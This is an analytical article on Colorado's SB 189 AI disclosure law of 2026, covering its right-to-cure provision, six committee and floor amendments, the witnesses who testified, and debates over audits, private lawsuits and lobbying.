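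Labor groups wanted Rodriguez to remove the right entirely. Jade Kelly, president of Communications Workers of America Local 7799, said the right took away one of the main protections workers and consumers have against discrimination, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). Her claim overstates the right's reach, because it applies only to the attorney general's enforcement of SB 189. An applicant who sues for discrimination doesn't have to give the employer 60 days first.

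Kelly's side had a better argument about incentives. A company that carelessly fails to provide its notices can wait until the state catches it, then comply without spending more than it should have spent earlier. The exception for knowing violations helps only if the attorney general can prove what the company knew.

Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made the opposite request. He asked Rodriguez to drop the expiry date and called the right a "critical Band-Aid" for an industry adjusting to new rules. He was particularly worried about small developers that sell to much larger companies. The possible penalties explain the concern, since each violation of the consumer-protection statute can cost up to $20,000. If a court treated every missing letter as a violation, the Denver company could in theory owe up to $39 million. A court is unlikely to impose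 that much for an honest mistake, but the possibility would still matter to a startup's investors.

Rodriguez refused both requests. He argued that the bill had been reduced to "no testing, no requirements" beyond disclosure, and that companies building this technology should know by 2030 whether they were making the disclosures. His argument is persuasive for established companies, which will have had three years to learn the rules, but less so for a startup founded in 2031.

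If the federal court's stay keeps the attorney general from enforcing the act until April 2027, the right to cure will also be useful to companies for less than the full three years. The whole subsection expires on January 1, 2030, so a company that breaks the law late in 2029 may get no time to fix the problem if the attorney general sues after that date.

### What the six amendments did

The most consequential amendment concerned dates. As introduced, the bill gave developers until January 1, 2027, but set no date for deployers. A Colorado act that names no effective date takes effect when the governor signs it if it contains a "safety clause," which declares that the act is urgently needed. Without the amendment, employers and landlords would apparently have had to give notices from May 14, months before the attorney general could write rules on their contents.

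The Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_L.001 Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* delayed most of the act until January 1, 2027, but let some of the rulemaking provisions take effect at once. It also delayed the repeal of the 2024 law. The introduced bill would have ended that law's duties on the day Polis signed it, but under the amendment they were still due to begin on June 30.

The same committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_L.002 Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, which replaced "other law" with "existing law" in six places, all in the provisions on lawsuits and liability. For example, SB 189 creates no joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law." The new wording emphasizes that applicants must sue under Colorado's existing statutes.

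The wording could also cause a dispute later. If the legislature passed an anti-discrimination law in 2028 that made developers and deployers jointly liable, "other law" would plainly include it, but a developer could argue that "existing law" means the law as it stood in 2026. That argument would probably fail if the new law were clear, since a legislature can override its own earlier acts. Careful drafters would still have to address it.

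The Senate Appropriations Committee added the $46,190 for the Department of Law through the Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_J.001 Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*. The amendment included no money for local governments. The Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, lists SB 189 in its *2026 laws enacted* (2026) as both an unfunded mandate and a law that increases municipal liability. A town that uses software to screen job applicants has to pay for its own notices and reviews.

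On the Senate floor, Rodriguez offered the other two Senate amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_L.003 Senate Floor Amendment* rewrote the sentence that treats insurers as compliant. The earlier version applied if "the insurer and any affiliated entities" were subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. Under one reading, a single affiliate outside those rules would have disqualified the whole corporate group. The new sentence covers the insurer and those affiliates that are subject to the rules.

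The Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_L.004 Senate Floor Amendment* added the effective-date clause and the safety clause to the list of sections that would take effect immediately. The Senate committee had left the effective-date clause off its list, so that clause would not have taken effect until January.

Two problems with dates remained when the bill reached the House Judiciary Committee. The appropriation was for a fiscal year beginning in July, but it would not have taken effect until January, halfway through that year and after most of the rulemaking. The act also applied to decisions made after "the effective date of this act," although it now had two effective dates. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB189_L.006 House Committee of Reference Amendment* made the money available on signing and replaced the phrase with January 1, 2027. Because of this two-sentence amendment, the bill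 had to return to the Senate.

### Who testified

The official summary of the Senate hearing on May 5, published by the Colorado General Assembly, lists these witnesses.

| Position | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Support | Anaya Robinson, ACLU of Colorado; Hillary Jorgensen and Michael Neil, Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition; Marissa Molina, Community Economic Defense Project; Brittany Morris Saunders and Annette Quintana, Colorado Technology Association; Kevin Vick, Colorado Education Association; Roger Gose, Colorado Association of School Executives; Joe Theine, Colorado Hospital Association; Adam Fox, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative; Jacob Altholz, American College of Emergency Physicians, Colorado chapter; Michelle Dally, as an individual |
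| Amend | Loren Furman, Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Jade Kelly, Communications Workers of America Local 7799; Alejandra Beatty, Boulder Area Labor Council; Serena Oduro, Data & Society Research Institute; Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports; Nina DiSalvo, Towards Justice; Louise Myrland, The Women's Foundation of Colorado; Zachary Taylor, Consumer Data Industry Association; Cameron Onumah, American Innovators Network; Jed Brown, as an individual |
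| Neutral | Berrick Abramson, the working group's facilitator |

The disagreement was no longer between business and consumer groups. The Colorado Technology Association and the ACLU of Colorado were on the same side, while the American Innovators Network and the Communications Workers both wanted changes, but in opposite directions. Robinson, Molina, Saunders, Gose and Fox had all served on the working group and supported the bill. Most requests for amendments came from organizations that had not taken part in the talks, or at least not prominently.

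The summary is an imperfect record of who sought changes. It lists Furman as seeking amendments, but The Sum & Substance presents her as a supporter and quotes her praising the bill. She may have registered as seeking amendments because the bill shortened the right to cure that her chamber had won in the draft. The summary also omits Robert Lindgren of the Colorado AFL-CIO and Andrew Wood of TechNet, a technology trade group, who both asked for changes, according to The Sum & Substance.

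At the House Judiciary Committee on May 8, the AFL-CIO's executive director, Dennis Dougherty, criticized the bill but did not formally oppose it. The Sum & Substance reported that Kim Brown Wilmsen, the Colorado Technology Association's board chair, called the bill "more workable than 205," the 2024 law, and said it better reflected the difference between developers and deployers.

### Impact assessments and audits

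Lindgren told senators that workers would have fewer protections without the 2024 law's risk analyses, impact assessments and annual reviews. Rodriguez, who had written those duties into the 2024 law, said of the new bill in committee, "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that." He presented the narrower bill as a response to the Trump administration's decision to take a different direction on AI.

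Federal policy only partly explains why developers' risk assessments were left out. Rodriguez's August 2025 rewrite had already dropped them, months before Trump's executive order. By May, restoring them would have meant renegotiating the concession that business members of the working group valued most. In the House, Bacon argued that developers should explain their systems mainly to the businesses using them, a justification that did not depend on federal policy.

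Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, wanted developers and deployers to audit their systems and report the results every year. An impact assessment may mostly describe what might go wrong, while an audit of the Denver company's software would compare how often it put men and women in the top 50. A regular report would have let outsiders see the results. The 2024 law required deployers to review their systems annually, but did not require them to publish or routinely report the results.

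New York City has required annual audits of some hiring software since 2023. Audits are a burden, particularly for a small landlord or a school district that buys software and cannot inspect it, and an employer with 30 applicants a year would have too few for a reliable audit. Legislators could have met those objections by requiring audits only from developers, who can combine results from many customers, but the sponsors did not pursue that compromise.

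In response to labor groups, Rodriguez also said he had written the bill to focus on consumer protection, not employment concerns. This explains why he did not treat the unions' requests as central, but the distinction is odd because the bill defines "consumer" to include employees and job applicants and covers hiring, firing and pay.

### Private lawsuits

Jed Brown, who teaches computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked senators to let individuals sue over violations. Citing studies that found widespread algorithmic discrimination, he predicted a flood of complaints. "The AG's office is not resourced for the massive scale of violations needing remedies," he said. The next day, the Senate Appropriations Committee gave the office money for 0.4 of a position. Mabrey made a request similar to Brown's in the House.

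The sponsors' main answer was the working group's bargain, which ruled out new private lawsuits but preserved existing discrimination claims. Brown and Mabrey wanted a remedy for people who receive no notice or explanation and therefore can't tell whether they have a discrimination claim.

That remedy would be hard to design. A missing letter rarely causes a loss that a court can measure, so legislatures that allow such lawsuits often set a fixed payment. At $500 for each of 1,950 applicants, the Denver company would owe $975,000 for its oversight, even if its software had treated everyone fairly. Companies had good reason to fear such a law in Colorado, because Illinois allows similar lawsuits over the collection of fingerprints and face scans, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one of them.

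Colorado had intermediate options. It could have let people sue only for an order to send the missing explanation, with their lawyers' fees paid if they won, or let district attorneys enforce the act, as labor, civil-rights and consumer groups had proposed in 2024. But legislators had little opportunity to explore these options because the working group's terms were fixed and the session was nearly over.

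### Sources of personal data

TechNet also failed to narrow the explanations that companies owe after an adverse decision. Wood warned that these explanations could reveal proprietary information. He wanted them to cover only the categories of personal information behind the decision, not the types and sources of that information.

For a rejected tenant, a category might be "rental history," and the source would be the screening company that supplied it. If that company has confused her with another woman of the same name, she can tell from the category what kind of mistake to look for, but she needs to know the source to keep the mistake from affecting her next rental application.

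SB 189 kept all three kinds of information. It had already met part of Wood's concern by letting companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. A list of data suppliers could be commercially sensitive without revealing how the software works, and whether it counts as a trade secret will depend on the company. Businesses took the dispute to the attorney general's rulemaking, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later argued against naming individual sources.

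### The case for accepting the compromise

Abramson told senators that "every substantive element of this framework represents a significant compromise." Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, concluded from this that legislators should thoroughly vet any change that had not come from the working group, because it might disrupt the balance. This was partly an argument about procedure, and it gave legislators a reason to refuse Oduro's audits without deciding whether audits were a good idea.

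However, Rodriguez had cut 30 days from the right to cure that business groups had negotiated for, and the coalition stayed together. The Chamber of Commerce still praised the bill, and Saunders testified in support. That suggests the agreement was less fragile than its defenders claimed, although how companies responded to losing 30 days is a poor guide to how they would have responded to private lawsuits.

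Furman defended the result as well as the process, saying, "We found the balance that addresses the interests of businesses and consumers." The ACLU of Colorado also argued that the bill held companies responsible for discrimination without burdening them so much that they would leave. The organization had given up a good deal, including the impact assessments and private lawsuits it had supported in 2024.

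The AFL-CIO had made the same requests in 2024 and judged the outcome more harshly. Dougherty mainly complained that nobody would have to look for discrimination before it happened. EPIC made a similar criticism of the attorney general's draft rules in October.

Coleman was answering critics of regulation, but his argument also bears on Dougherty's complaint. "We would not allow a human being to operate without standards of recourse," he said, and he argued that a machine should face the same rule. SB 189 does fairly well by that comparison, since most private employers don't have to study their human managers for bias every year either. But the comparison fails on scale, because a biased manager affects the applicants at only one company. If a hundred employers buy the same ranking software, it can reject the same woman at all of them for the same two-year gap, and no single employer would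 see the pattern.

How much consumers lost depends partly on whether Colorado would ever have enforced the 2024 law. Bacon's defense of the bill as a "hop" in the right direction makes sense if the state would not have enforced that law. Dougherty seems to have accepted this when he said the bill might be the best legislators could do for now.

### Did money defeat the 2024 law?

Rodriguez told the Senate committee that technology companies had spent "massive amounts of money" to influence AI policy, and that the 2024 law could not withstand the spending. Colorado Newsline made the stronger claim, in its headline, that the money "doomed" the law.

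He gave no total. Colorado lobbyists report to the secretary of state what their clients pay them and which bills they work on, so the records could show whether spending rose after 2024. Spending on a single law would be harder to measure, because one client's payment may cover work on many bills. The size of the spending is unproven without figures for both technology companies and the groups on the other side.

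Even if the total were large, it would still be unclear what the money achieved. Polis, Weiser, school districts, hospitals and banks had their own objections to the 2024 law, some about costs unrelated to the technology industry's interests. These objections could have forced a rewrite even if technology companies had spent very little.

Rodriguez had blamed "big tech" for the collapse of the August 2025 deal. His claim best fits the dispute over liability, where developers had the terms they wanted nine months later. But in 2026 startup groups failed to make the right to cure permanent, and TechNet failed to narrow the disclosures.

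Lobbying reports would also omit influence gained through access. Colorado Newsline reported that Polis convened the working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president then had a seat in the private talks. Consumer and civil-rights groups also had seats, so access did not guarantee anyone the result they wanted, but it let the members settle most of the bill before the unions and researchers who testified in May could ask for changes.
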